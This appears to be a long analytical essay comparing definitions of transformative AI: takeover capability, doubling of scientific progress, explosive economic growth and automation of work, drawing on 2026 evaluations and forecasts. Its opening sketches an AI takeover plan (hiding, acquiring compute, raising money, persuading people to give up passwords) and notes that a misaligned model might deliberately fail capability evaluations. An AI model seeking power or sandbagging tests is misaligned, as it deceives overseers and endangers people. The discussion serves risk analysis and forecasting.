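Besides breaking into networks, an AI trying to take over the world might need to stay hidden, find computers to run its copies, raise money, and control enough people or machines to act in the physical world. Suppose a plan has five necessary steps, and the AI has an independent 90% chance of completing each one. The plan has a 59% chance of working. If the chance for one step is only 5%, the plan's chance falls to about 3%, even if the AI is very good at hacking. But failing at one step might not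 stop an AI that had alternatives. It could pay people to do what its robots couldn't, or persuade someone to hand over a password it couldn't steal.

Even for hacking alone, the results depend on the test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation using real software and hardware, found that the model succeeded on 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but on none of the "Elite" ones. Its success rate on the "Medium" challenges was 30%, lower than on the "Hard" ones, so even specialists seem to have trouble predicting which challenges will be difficult for AI.

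Evaluations like these are better at providing reassurance that AI hasn't crossed the threshold than at showing that it has. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy was some evidence that it couldn't seize power by hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded, so the evaluation provides no such reassurance about it, but this doesn't show that it could take over. A failure is reassuring only if the model tried its best, and a misaligned model with strategic awareness might not.

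### Planning for a deadline nobody can see

The reader who told Ord that people would argue for years about whether AI could take over was probably right. Two experts could agree about every result from AISI and still disagree about how well defenders would respond, how likely success has to be, or whether a group of systems counts. More evidence might not settle the argument quickly. Carlsmith compares the situation to climate change, where the first calculations of the greenhouse effect date from 1896 but a scientific consensus began to form only in the 1980s.

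But people can plan for a deadline without being able to identify exactly when it falls. Engineers don't know exactly how much weight would make a bridge collapse, so they set a limit well below their best estimate. An alignment researcher can discount each project by the chance that it comes too late, as Ord does with books, even if nobody ever agrees on the exact date. Kokotajlo, like Ord, prefers a vague definition of what matters to a precise definition of something else.

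Probabilities are less useful to a government that wants to ban any AI able to take over. A regulator would need a test with a clear, public result, and to be safe, it would have to set the threshold well below the ability to take over. The law would then also stop some models that were never dangerous. Engineers accept the same problem when they set weight limits for bridges, because sending a lorry on a detour costs little. Stopping a leading AI company's newest model could cost billions, so the company would have a strong incentive to argue that its model was harmless.

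## Defining it by the rate of scientific and technological progress

The other half of Ord's definition requires AI to be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress, so that a decade's advances take five years. This is an effect threshold, so being able to speed up research isn't enough. The case for using this threshold alone is more about how much time people have to adjust than about who controls the future. New weapons, medicines and machines change the world even if AI never seizes power, and the faster they arrive, the less time governments have to deal with each one.

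### Automating research

Karnofsky first defined transformative AI by the size of the change it causes. His later *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* describes a particular kind of AI that could cause that change, which he calls PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement"). PASTA is AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. It could be one system or a collection in which some systems design experiments or write papers while others check the results and manage the work. It could be much narrower than AGI, as could the literature-reading system that Karnofsky imagined in 2016.

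His case depends on the claim that the number of people limits progress. Computers already do a lot of scientific work, but people still have to do the rest, and their number grows slowly. If AI could do all of it, a company could add researchers by copying software. Those researchers could then find cheaper ways to run copies, and the additional copies would produce more ideas, including ideas for running still more. Karnofsky thought this loop could make progress explosive even if the AI researchers were only as good as human ones.

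PASTA is a capability threshold, though, and Karnofsky didn't specify how much faster research has to go. Computers now do nearly all the calculations that scientists once did by hand, and AI might take over the rest of scientists' work piece by piece. The rate of progress might double before PASTA exists.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, do give a number. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade or less. Their argument has four steps:

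1. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.
2. AI research effort, which they measure by the number of human researchers needed to contribute as much, could grow at least 25-fold a year on the trends of early 2025. More chips for running AI account for a factor of 2.5, and greater efficiency accounts for a factor of 10.
3. This makes little difference while AI contributes little. But once AI contributes as much as all human researchers, which they think likely within two decades, total effort starts to grow at close to AI's rate.
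4. Even if AI's growth then slows to fivefold a year, its research effort rises about ten-million-fold in the next decade. In their model, a 600-fold rise in total effort is enough for a century of progress.

The model allows for two kinds of diminishing returns. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further advance takes more work, and when more of them work at once, they duplicate more of each other's efforts. MacAskill and Moorhouse also accept that research needs equipment and experiments, which AI can't increase as easily as it can increase thinking. They account for this by supposing that research effort has to rise by a further factor of ten, and still find a century's worth of progress in a decade more likely than not.

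That leaves a very large margin, but the allowance of ten is a guess. A drug trial that has to follow patients for five years will still take at least five years, even with a thousand times more thinking. The argument therefore depends more on how much research can avoid such waits than on the growth in AI research effort.

### Twice as fast or ten times as fast

A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up, while Ord requires only a twofold one. If the speed-up began in 2026, technology that would otherwise arrive in 2126 would arrive in 2036 at the tenfold rate and in 2076 at the twofold rate.

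MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate a tenfold speed-up by imagining the twentieth century at that pace. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. At double speed, the crisis would last six and a half days, which is uncomfortable but leaves time to sleep and consult people. MacAskill and Moorhouse also compare a tenfold speed-up to everyone being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day while technology advances at its normal rate. For a twofold speed-up, people would be awake for a little over eight hours.

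Fitting a century of progress into a decade also takes far more research than fitting two decades into one. Suppose, in a simplified version of the model, that each advance takes a fixed amount of work no matter when it is made, and that effort has to grow by 4% a year to keep progress steady. The next hundred years of research then add up to about 1,240 times this year's effort, and the next twenty years to about 30 times. To do the hundred years of research in a decade, effort must average 124 times today's level, which means roughly doubling every year. To do the twenty years of research in a decade, it must average only three times today's level, which means growing by about 23% a year.

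Good tools for human scientists might therefore double the rate of progress, but a tenfold speed-up probably requires AI to do almost all of the work. A doubling may also fall short of a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. It is more convincing as an early sign of such a change, but only if whatever doubled the pace can keep increasing it.

### From a faster task to faster science

When people say that AI makes research some number of times faster, they may mean any of four things:

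- *Time saved on a task:* how much faster someone finishes one piece of work, such as writing a program.
- *Added research labour:* how much more work researchers get done overall, as if they had all started working faster.
- *The pace of AI R&D:* how fast AI systems are improving compared with before.
- *The pace of all science and technology:* how fast every field together is advancing, which is what Ord's definition concerns.

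AI can make one research task much faster while barely speeding up science as a whole. Suppose AI lets a biologist write her analysis code four times as fast. Coding took a quarter of her working time, so she now gets about 23% more done in a week. But half the time on each of her projects goes to waiting for cells to grow, so the projects go only about 10% faster. If one in five projects worldwide gets the same speedup and the rest get none, science as a whole speeds up by 2%.

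AI R&D needs its own category because most of it happens on computers, where AI can help most easily, and because AI companies get the newest models first. Progress there also improves the tools that every other field uses. But if AI R&D made up 3% of the world's research, doubling its pace would at first add only 3% to the total.

### The bottleneck formula

The biologist's numbers come from a simple formula:

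speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here *f* is the share of the original working time spent on tasks that AI accelerates, and *s* is how many times faster those tasks now go. The formula is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a program runs with extra processors.

If AI does 60 days' worth of the work in a 100-day project five times as fast, that part takes 12 days. The other 40 days remain, so the project takes 52 days, a speed-up of 1.92 times (100/52). The pace doesn't quite double, even though most of the work goes five times as fast. If AI instead makes half the work instantaneous, 50 days remain, and the pace only just doubles.

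The formula also gives the acceleration needed to reach each threshold:

| Share of the work that AI accelerates | Acceleration needed to double the pace | Acceleration needed for a tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Instantaneous | Impossible |
| 60% | 6 times | Impossible |
| 80% | 2.7 times | Impossible |
| 90% | 2.3 times | Instantaneous |
| 95% | 2.1 times | 19 times |
| 99% | 2.0 times | 11 times |

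Whether AI doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress depends more on how much of the work it does than on how fast it does each part. Progress can't become ten times faster unless AI also shortens most of the experiments, approvals and waiting.

Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, accepts a version of this objection to his own argument. If AI could automate only 99% of the tasks in research, the remaining 1%, such as running experiments or getting a regulator's permission, might hold everything else back. Under the formula, research can still go up to 100 times as fast if those remaining tasks take 1% of the time. The objection is much stronger if they take half the time, as a long clinical trial might. Karnofsky answers that AI wouldn't need to automate every field, because fast progress in a few, such as computers, solar panels and robots, might be enough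 to transform the world.

The formula depends on several assumptions:

- *The steps happen one after another.* If a laboratory analyses one experiment while it runs the next, the slower activity sets the pace, and speeding up the other may achieve nothing.
- *The mix of work stays the same.* In practice, researchers may use more of whatever has become cheap, such as simulations, to avoid some of what is still slow.
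- *The remaining work takes as long as before.* AI could lengthen it by producing more code for people to check, or shorten it by designing better experiments.
- *A finished project is worth as much as before.* If AI mostly helps people to finish minor projects, the number of projects can double without progress doubling.

MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly reject the assumption about the mix. If thinking became extremely abundant, people could spend the equivalent of millions of years of research on choosing the most informative experiments. They could also search old data for overlooked results and use robots to run more experiments at once. This would shrink the slow part of research and raise the formula's ceiling. But the robots would take time to build, and some waits can't be shortened much.

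The formula also applies only to the steps of a project, which all have to happen, and not to separate fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that overall progress across fields is an average. Suppose that fields responsible for a fifth of all progress speed up sixfold while the others continue at the same pace. Overall progress then doubles, since 0.8 + (0.2 × 6) = 2. Putting the same numbers into the bottleneck formula would wrongly give 1.2. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could supply a century of progress in a decade even if medicine stood still. The arithmetic is right, but many people would hesitate to say that progress had sped up tenfold if doctors had no new treatments to offer.

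### Measuring the pace of all research

The pace of science and technology has no agreed measure, so checking Ord's threshold requires a proxy, such as productivity growth. Economists estimate how much of the growth in output comes from extra workers and equipment, and attribute much of the rest to better technology. An advantage of this measure is that it counts only inventions that turn out to be useful. But inventions don't affect it until businesses adopt them, and some discoveries, such as those about black holes, may never affect it.

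It is also noisy. Suppose this kind of productivity normally grows by 1% a year, but recessions and other disturbances typically move the annual figure up or down by 1.5 percentage points. If AI doubled the trend to 2%, economists would need about nine years of data before the change exceeded two standard errors, a common test for telling a real change from chance.

Patents appear sooner, but AI makes applications cheaper to write, so their number could double without any increase in invention. Counting only the patents that later inventors cite would filter out many trivial ones, but citations take years to accumulate. Patent counts also leave out most of mathematics and basic physics.

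The third option is to ask experts in each field how long the past year's advances would have taken at the old pace. This addresses the question most directly, and it works within a single field, such as black hole research. However, the experts would have to imagine a world without AI, and someone would have to decide how to weigh advances in different fields, such as new theorems against a malaria vaccine. Expert judgement still seems the best of the three options for an early answer, with productivity data as a check some years later.

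Any of these measures also needs a baseline, which Ord does not specify. *PASTA and Progress* describes a common view among people who study progress, that growth was fast until about 1971 and has been slow since. If technology now advances at two-thirds of its earlier pace, reaching double the earlier pace would take a threefold speed-up from today's pace, rather than a twofold one.

The baseline also has to stay fixed. If AI raised the pace of research by 10% every year, the pace would be double its 2026 level after a little over seven years, but comparing each year with the one before would never show more than a 10% rise. A third possibility is to compare the actual pace with what it would have been without AI. If discoveries were getting so much harder that the pace would otherwise have halved, AI could double the rate of progress by this measure while the actual pace stayed the same.

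### Evidence from AI companies

Most of the evidence so far concerns programmers. In its mid-2026 forecast update, the AI Futures Project gathered estimates of *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought these figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part in the study. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at 4 on average. Kokotajlo's estimate was 2. These figures all measure time saved on coding. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, privately estimated that AI's help was equivalent to multiplying all labour in AI R&D by 1.7.

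There are good reasons to discount staff estimates of their own speed. METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had cited in an earlier risk report and found that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the sample size and question framing, and noted that people have trouble judging how much AI speeds them up. The change over time may be more informative, because a steady bias affects every survey alike. Anthropic's figures rose from 1.25 to 4 in about seven months. But the earlier number was a median among 30 heavy users and the later one a geometric mean, so part of the rise may come from the change of method.

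OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, were running in its research organisation for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) objects that this figure measures running time rather than research. An agent that runs all day and produces nothing useful still counts as a full workday. OpenAI itself expected overall progress to lag behind its usage figures, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

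The company followed this in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which examines whether the agents succeed. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without human help, the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the harder coding tasks involved in running finished models.

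A success rate can be converted into time saved, though it isn't itself one of the four quantities. Suppose a researcher spends half an hour explaining a three-hour task to an agent and checking the result, and does the task herself if the agent fails. With a 46% success rate, a task takes her 2.1 hours on average, so she works about 1.4 times as fast. With half that success rate, she would work only 1.07 times as fast. Doubling the success rate raises the gain in speed roughly sixfold, because at the lower rate explaining and checking use up most of the time the agent saves. The figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and the researchers may have kept the ones they expected agents to fail.

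Real research also seems to be much harder for AI than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that the length of task forecasters infer from benchmark scores that AI can complete 80% of the time was 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal data showed, and 41 times longer than Google's. Using benchmarks to estimate *f* in the bottleneck formula would therefore probably give too high a value.

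The most direct evidence on the pace of AI R&D itself is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The main result, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding nineteen months (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on an index that combines many benchmarks.

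*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached that conclusion. The index also covers mainly well-defined tasks, at which AI may be improving faster than at messier ones.

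Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much research labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. AI improves through more computing power and better software, so if computing power grows no faster than before, software must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Software research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, doubling software progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that Anthropic's researchers now need to be working about ten times as fast. The researchers' own informal estimate is about twelve times.

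On these numbers, tenfold labour only doubles the pace, even in the field where AI helps most. But the tenfold figure is inferred from METR's result, and it depends on how well extra labour can make up for scarce experiments. In Cotra's model, extra labour can always do so to some extent, and a hundred times the labour makes software progress ten times as fast. In the bottleneck formula, speeding up half the work a hundredfold makes the whole only 1.98 times as fast. Greenblatt's figure of 1.7 would imply, in Cotra's model, that software was improving only about 1.3 times as fast, which is far too little to explain METR's result. Either researchers sped up a great deal in a few months, or at least one of these numbers is wrong.

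Anthropic's safety policy also includes a doubling threshold. As Cotra describes it, overall AI progress has to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the automation of AI R&D has to be the plausible cause. Unlike Ord's definition, this specifies a baseline and a cause. There is still room for argument about when the threshold is crossed, even though it was written for one company with good internal data. Anthropic has said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already has.

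The AI laboratory Google DeepMind also credits AI with speeding up its work. Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities in an interview published on 29 November. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. The article also links self-improvement to more frequent releases, but a company can release models more often without improving them faster. Kavukcuoglu's remark doesn't measure the pace of AI R&D either. If improvements are getting harder to find, AI could be contributing a great deal just to keep progress steady.

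### From AI research to the rest of science

None of the AI companies' figures measures the pace of all science and technology, and neither would figures for the time that AI saves scientists in other fields. If AI saved every scientist seven hours in a 40-hour week, they could do about 1.2 times as much work.

The scientists wouldn't necessarily make discoveries 1.2 times as fast. If AI mainly helped them come up with hypotheses, later stages such as testing and checking would become the bottleneck, and untested ideas would pile up. To do twice as much work in the same week, the scientists would have to save 20 hours instead of seven. Even that wouldn't double the pace of science if there were no more laboratories to test the extra hypotheses.

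## Defining it by economic effect or by comparison with human workers

The main attraction of defining transformative AI by economic growth or by comparison with workers is that forecasters can start from existing data and other people can check their forecasts. Governments publish official statistics on output and employment, and employers know what their workers cost, but nobody publishes official statistics on the pace of science.

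### Growth in world output

Ajeya Cotra quantified Karnofsky's comparison with the industrial revolution in a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy. She told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that transformative AI makes growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her colleague Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, quotes a looser version from her draft, in which AI causes gross world product, the total output of all countries, to grow by "~20-30% per year". Davidson studied growth above 30%, which he called explosive.

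These thresholds aren't quite the same. An economy that doubles every two and a half years grows by 32% a year, while one that grows by 20% a year takes nearly four years to double. After a decade, the world economy would be six times its original size at 20% and fourteen times at 30%. The choice of threshold would hardly affect the date it was reached if growth jumped from 3% to 40% within a year, but if growth climbed by two percentage points a year, it would reach 20% six years before it reached 32%.

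A definition based only on annual growth could also be met by recovery from a disaster. If a war cut world output by 40% and rebuilding raised it by 50% the next year, the world would still be 10% poorer than before the war. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) therefore requires a year's output to exceed 130% of the highest level in any earlier year. It relies on statistical agencies to calculate output, but their figures may not measure the right thing. If AI gave everyone free legal advice, people would be better off, but measured output might fall because they stopped paying lawyers.

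Recent history gives little reason to expect such growth. Output per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. But Davidson points out that growth accelerated over the longer run. World growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. He explains this with a loop in which new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop ended around 1880, when people began to have fewer children as they got richer. AI that could replace people in production and research might restore it, because extra output could pay for more AI systems as it once fed more people.

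*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviewed the economic models and found that automating production alone would be enough to raise growth dramatically. If machines could do all the work of making things, including more machines, the number of workers would no longer limit output. Workers would also receive a smaller share of income.

Davidson concluded that explosive growth this century was plausible but far from certain. A few tasks that AI couldn't do might hold everything else back, as they might in research. In the most comprehensive survey he could find, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. He gave this somewhat less weight because the survey had shown the experts data only from 1900 onwards and hadn't mentioned AI.

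Cotra liked the growth definition for much the same reasons that Karnofsky had liked his, but she admitted to Filan that it lacks concreteness. Her forecast dates a capability threshold rather than the economic effect in her definition. She estimated when somebody could afford the computing power to train a single model that *would* transform the economy if many copies were in use everywhere. Reading her date as the year when growth reaches 20% leaves out the time it takes to build data centres, reorganise companies and persuade customers.

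The growth definition also misses slow transformations. World output grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020 without annual growth ever approaching 20%. If AI gradually came to do all human work over the next century while growth stayed at 3%, the world would be transformed and nineteen times richer, but AI would never have crossed the threshold. And as Kokotajlo argued, AI might take over before growth had risen at all.

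### Half of all work

A threshold based on work is closer to what many people fear. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, define transformative AI as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing humans in at least 50% of economically useful work. Either one general system or thousands of narrow ones together could meet this definition.

In 2018 they surveyed people at three AI conferences, asking about "human tasks" instead of "transformative AI". Human tasks meant all the tasks that people currently do for pay. The median respondent thought that AI could feasibly do 21.5% of them already, and would be able to do 40% in five years and 60% in ten. These answers concern what AI could do, whereas the definition requires it to have replaced people. Like Cotra, they used a capability threshold in place of an effect threshold to forecast a date.

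Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted tasks rather than jobs because AI might do half of what a lawyer does without replacing any lawyers. But a count of tasks doesn't show how much work they involve. Suppose a hospital pays people to do 100 different tasks, and AI learns to do 60 of them, such as typing letters and booking appointments. If those 60 take up only 20% of the staff's hours, AI can do more than half the tasks but far less than half the work. In a later model published by Open Philanthropy, Davidson dealt with this by weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. He also required that people could run enough copies of the AI to replace everyone doing the task.

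The threshold also depends on which year's work the forecaster has in mind. Two centuries ago most people worked on farms. In rich countries, machines have since taken on well over half of the work those people did, but their descendants found other jobs. AI could likewise replace humans in half of the work of 2018 while nearly everyone who wanted a job still had one. This threshold is therefore very different from Ord's example of AI making half of all people permanently unemployable, although both use the figure of 50%.

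### Every task, or nearly every remote job

Katja Grace and colleagues, who run large surveys of AI researchers, use the strictest comparison with workers. They say "high-level machine intelligence" is achieved when unaided machines can do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey Karnofsky relied on in 2016 used the same term for AI that could do *most* professions as well as a typical person, a much weaker requirement.

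Grace and colleagues also ask about the "full automation of labour", which arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. This sounds like the same event as the first, since an occupation is a collection of tasks. But Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, report medians of 2047 for the first event and 2116 for full automation. They explain the gap by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment. This seems to be a mistake, because the question is about when people *could* build the machines, not when anyone will use them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the two questions as logically equivalent in their discussion of an earlier round of the survey, which had a similar gap.

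The more likely explanation is that people think of different obstacles when they picture a surgeon's whole career than when they picture a list of tasks. This weakens the case for exact definitions a little, because experts gave answers 69 years apart to nearly the same question even though the wording was fairly precise.

Because the definition covers "every task", the date when AI meets it depends on the hardest task, which might well be a physical one, such as fixing the plumbing in an old house. A condition limited to remote jobs doesn't require robots. Ord considered and rejected one such condition, that AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. AI could meet it without being able to do the work of a nurse, a farmer or an electrician.

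The AI Futures Project has a similar threshold for what it calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The notes to its *AI Futures Model* (2025) give a more exact definition. TED-AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US if it were sent back to the present day and given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It doesn't have to do all of those jobs at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of them using half of the country's computing power for AI.

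This is a good way to write a threshold. Imagining the AI in the present day keeps the list of jobs fixed as AI takes some of them over, and the limit on computing power excludes a system that needs so much of it that only a few copies could run. But the exact version doesn't quite match the summary. Most remote workers aren't top experts, so an AI could replace competent recruiters, claims handlers and junior accountants without matching the best lawyers or physicists. Conversely, an AI that beat the best experts at nearly every separate task might still fail to do a whole job for months without help.

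The group has since described TED-AI in a third way. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say it can automate all white-collar work, instead of 95% of remote jobs. The remaining 5% could matter a good deal if it contains the hardest jobs.

### Automated Coder

According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an Automated Coder exists when a company developing AGI would rather lay off all of its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's model uses a more technical definition, which requires the AI, working alone with 5% of the company's computing power, to get as much coding done as the human engineers would without AI.

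Both versions compare AI without engineers to engineers without AI, but a real company has both. Suppose its engineers alone would produce 100 units of software a week, the AI alone would produce 110, and together they produce 300. The AI is an Automated Coder, but the company would still want to keep its engineers, because without them output would fall to 110. People watching for layoffs would miss the Automated Coder's arrival, and only the company would have the data to detect it.

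The milestone does connect to public data through METR's "time horizon", the length of the coding tasks AI can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long people take. The AI Futures Project extends this trend, but it has to guess what horizon an Automated Coder needs. In early 2026 Kokotajlo cut his guess from three years to one, at an 80% success rate, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also thought the horizon was doubling every four months. At that rate, his new guess alone brings the date forward by about six months.

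By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) considered this a huge weakness and weren't sure that any finite time horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. This method uses estimates of the speed-up instead of a guess about time horizons, but those estimates vary widely.

The Automated Coder milestone covers only the coding part of research. An AI might write all of a company's code while people still decide which experiments to run and what the results mean, an ability the group calls research taste. The group's next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, requires both coding and research taste. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. Both milestones concern work inside one company, so AI could reach them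 without anything changing outside it.

### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described such a system as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could do anything a person can do through a computer and work by itself for days or weeks. Its developer could run millions of copies, each working roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. Amodei summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

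The description gives a vivid idea of the system, but it would be hard to say whether a given model fits it. Ryan Greenblatt tried to fix this in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025. He inferred that powerful AI should be able to do three things:

- Automate AI R&D completely or almost completely, so that AI improves without human help at least about as fast as it would with human researchers.
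- Automate nearly all the remote scientific work at any one company or laboratory, in most of the relevant fields.
- Automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough copies to do perhaps a quarter of that work in the US at the same time.

Greenblatt would call the prediction clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously couldn't do *any* of these. He expected the first to be the easiest to judge, at least for people inside AI companies. Outsiders might have to wait to judge it if a company didn't release its best model. He gave powerful AI about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027.

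He also worked backwards from the prediction to earlier milestones. If powerful AI were to arrive in March 2027, then by March 2026 AI should succeed at most engineering tasks that take a person a day, and by June research engineers should be working almost three times as fast. OpenAI's agents had a 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, which falls short of even the March milestone. But Anthropic's staff had already reported a fourfold speed-up in April, which exceeds the June milestone. The two figures come from different companies, and the speed-up is self-reported. Still, whether Anthropic's prediction seems to be failing or ahead of schedule depends on whether one looks at task success or reported speed.

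### How much cost and scale matter

Definitions also differ in whether AI has to be affordable and whether anyone has to be using it:

| Threshold | Does AI have to be affordable? | Does it have to be in use? |
|---|---|---|
| World output grows by 20–30% a year | Yes, because AI that cost too much wouldn't raise output | Yes |
| AI replaces humans in half of useful work | In practice, or employers would keep their workers | Yes, though the 2018 survey asked only what was feasible |
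| Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Yes | No |
| AI could replace 99% of remote jobs | Not stated | No |
| TED-AI | It has to work within a limit on computing power | No |
| Automated Coder | It has to work within 5% of the company's computing power | No |
| "Powerful AI" | Its developer has to be able to run millions of copies | No |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, show how much these requirements can lower a probability estimate. They wrote it for an Open Philanthropy contest whose organisers defined AGI as something like AI that people could quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean that such systems must be in use at scale by 2043. They set the cost limit at $25 an hour, including training and any robot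 bodies.

They then listed ten things that had to happen and estimated the chance of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened. Multiplying these chances gives the total. The last row combines their five estimates for events that might stop progress:

| Requirement | Chance, given the earlier ones | Chance of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody invents the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
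| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation, delays caused by AI, war, pandemics and depressions don't derail progress | 38% | 0.4% |

The requirements for cost, robots and production account for most of the difference. Without them, the remaining estimates multiply to 9%, more than twenty times as high. The comparison is rough because the estimates depend on one another. For example, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected governments to regulate AI partly because its falling cost would threaten jobs, and governments might worry less about an AI that hardly anyone could afford.

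AI could advance a great deal without meeting their definition. AI as intelligent as humans could advise governments and write best-selling books and well-cited scientific papers, but it wouldn't count if it needed too much computing power. Robots that could do most physical work wouldn't count if they cost more than low-paid workers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected stunning advances by 2043, so their estimate of "<1%" is compatible with a future that most people would call transformed.

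They conceded that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low answer. A forecaster can miss other routes to the same result, or forget that each estimate should assume success at the earlier steps, which might make the later ones easier. They thought they had avoided both mistakes, for example by assuming that a world close to AGI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than the world does now.

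The cost estimate is more doubtful. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the human brain to estimate that AGI would need 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second. Cotra's central estimate was about 10<sup>15</sup>, at least 100,000 times lower. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and would improve by a factor of no more than about 100 within fifteen years. Using Cotra's estimate would eliminate that 100,000-fold gap.

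Some AI work is already cheap enough, at well under $25 an hour. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against the UK AI Security Institute's test network cost about $11 an hour, for work that would normally require highly paid specialists. This is only one kind of work, though, and an AI may achieve more or less in an hour than a person would.

The cost limit also makes the definition a poor guide to the risk of takeover. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders distinguish dangers that come from AI doing ordinary work in bulk from those that come from a single extraordinary feat, such as designing a virus that could wipe out humanity. Cost and scale don't matter for the second kind, since one such feat would be enough. They assumed that the contest's judges were worried about the first kind, and chose their requirements accordingly. AI able to take over might therefore arrive long before AI that meets the cost limit.

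### How near the thresholds look in late 2026

Transformative AI still looks far off by the economic definitions. World output is growing at roughly its usual 3% a year, about a tenth of the rate in Cotra's definition, and no large economy has mass unemployment because of AI.

AI companies' revenue is growing much faster. At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project put the leading companies' revenue at about $20 billion a year, or roughly 0.02% of world output, and found that it was growing about fourfold a year. If this continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The group gives this calculation some weight but admits to "something silly" about it, because every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

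Revenue also differs from what AI adds to output. A firm that spends $1,000 on AI instead of on older software may add nothing to output, while a firm that gets $10,000 worth of extra work for its $1,000 adds far more than the $1,000 counted as revenue.

The comparisons with human workers make AI look much closer to the thresholds. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI is now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, based on METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast gave this less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026. They all now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. However, the biggest reason for the change was METR's report,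 which covers only one company.

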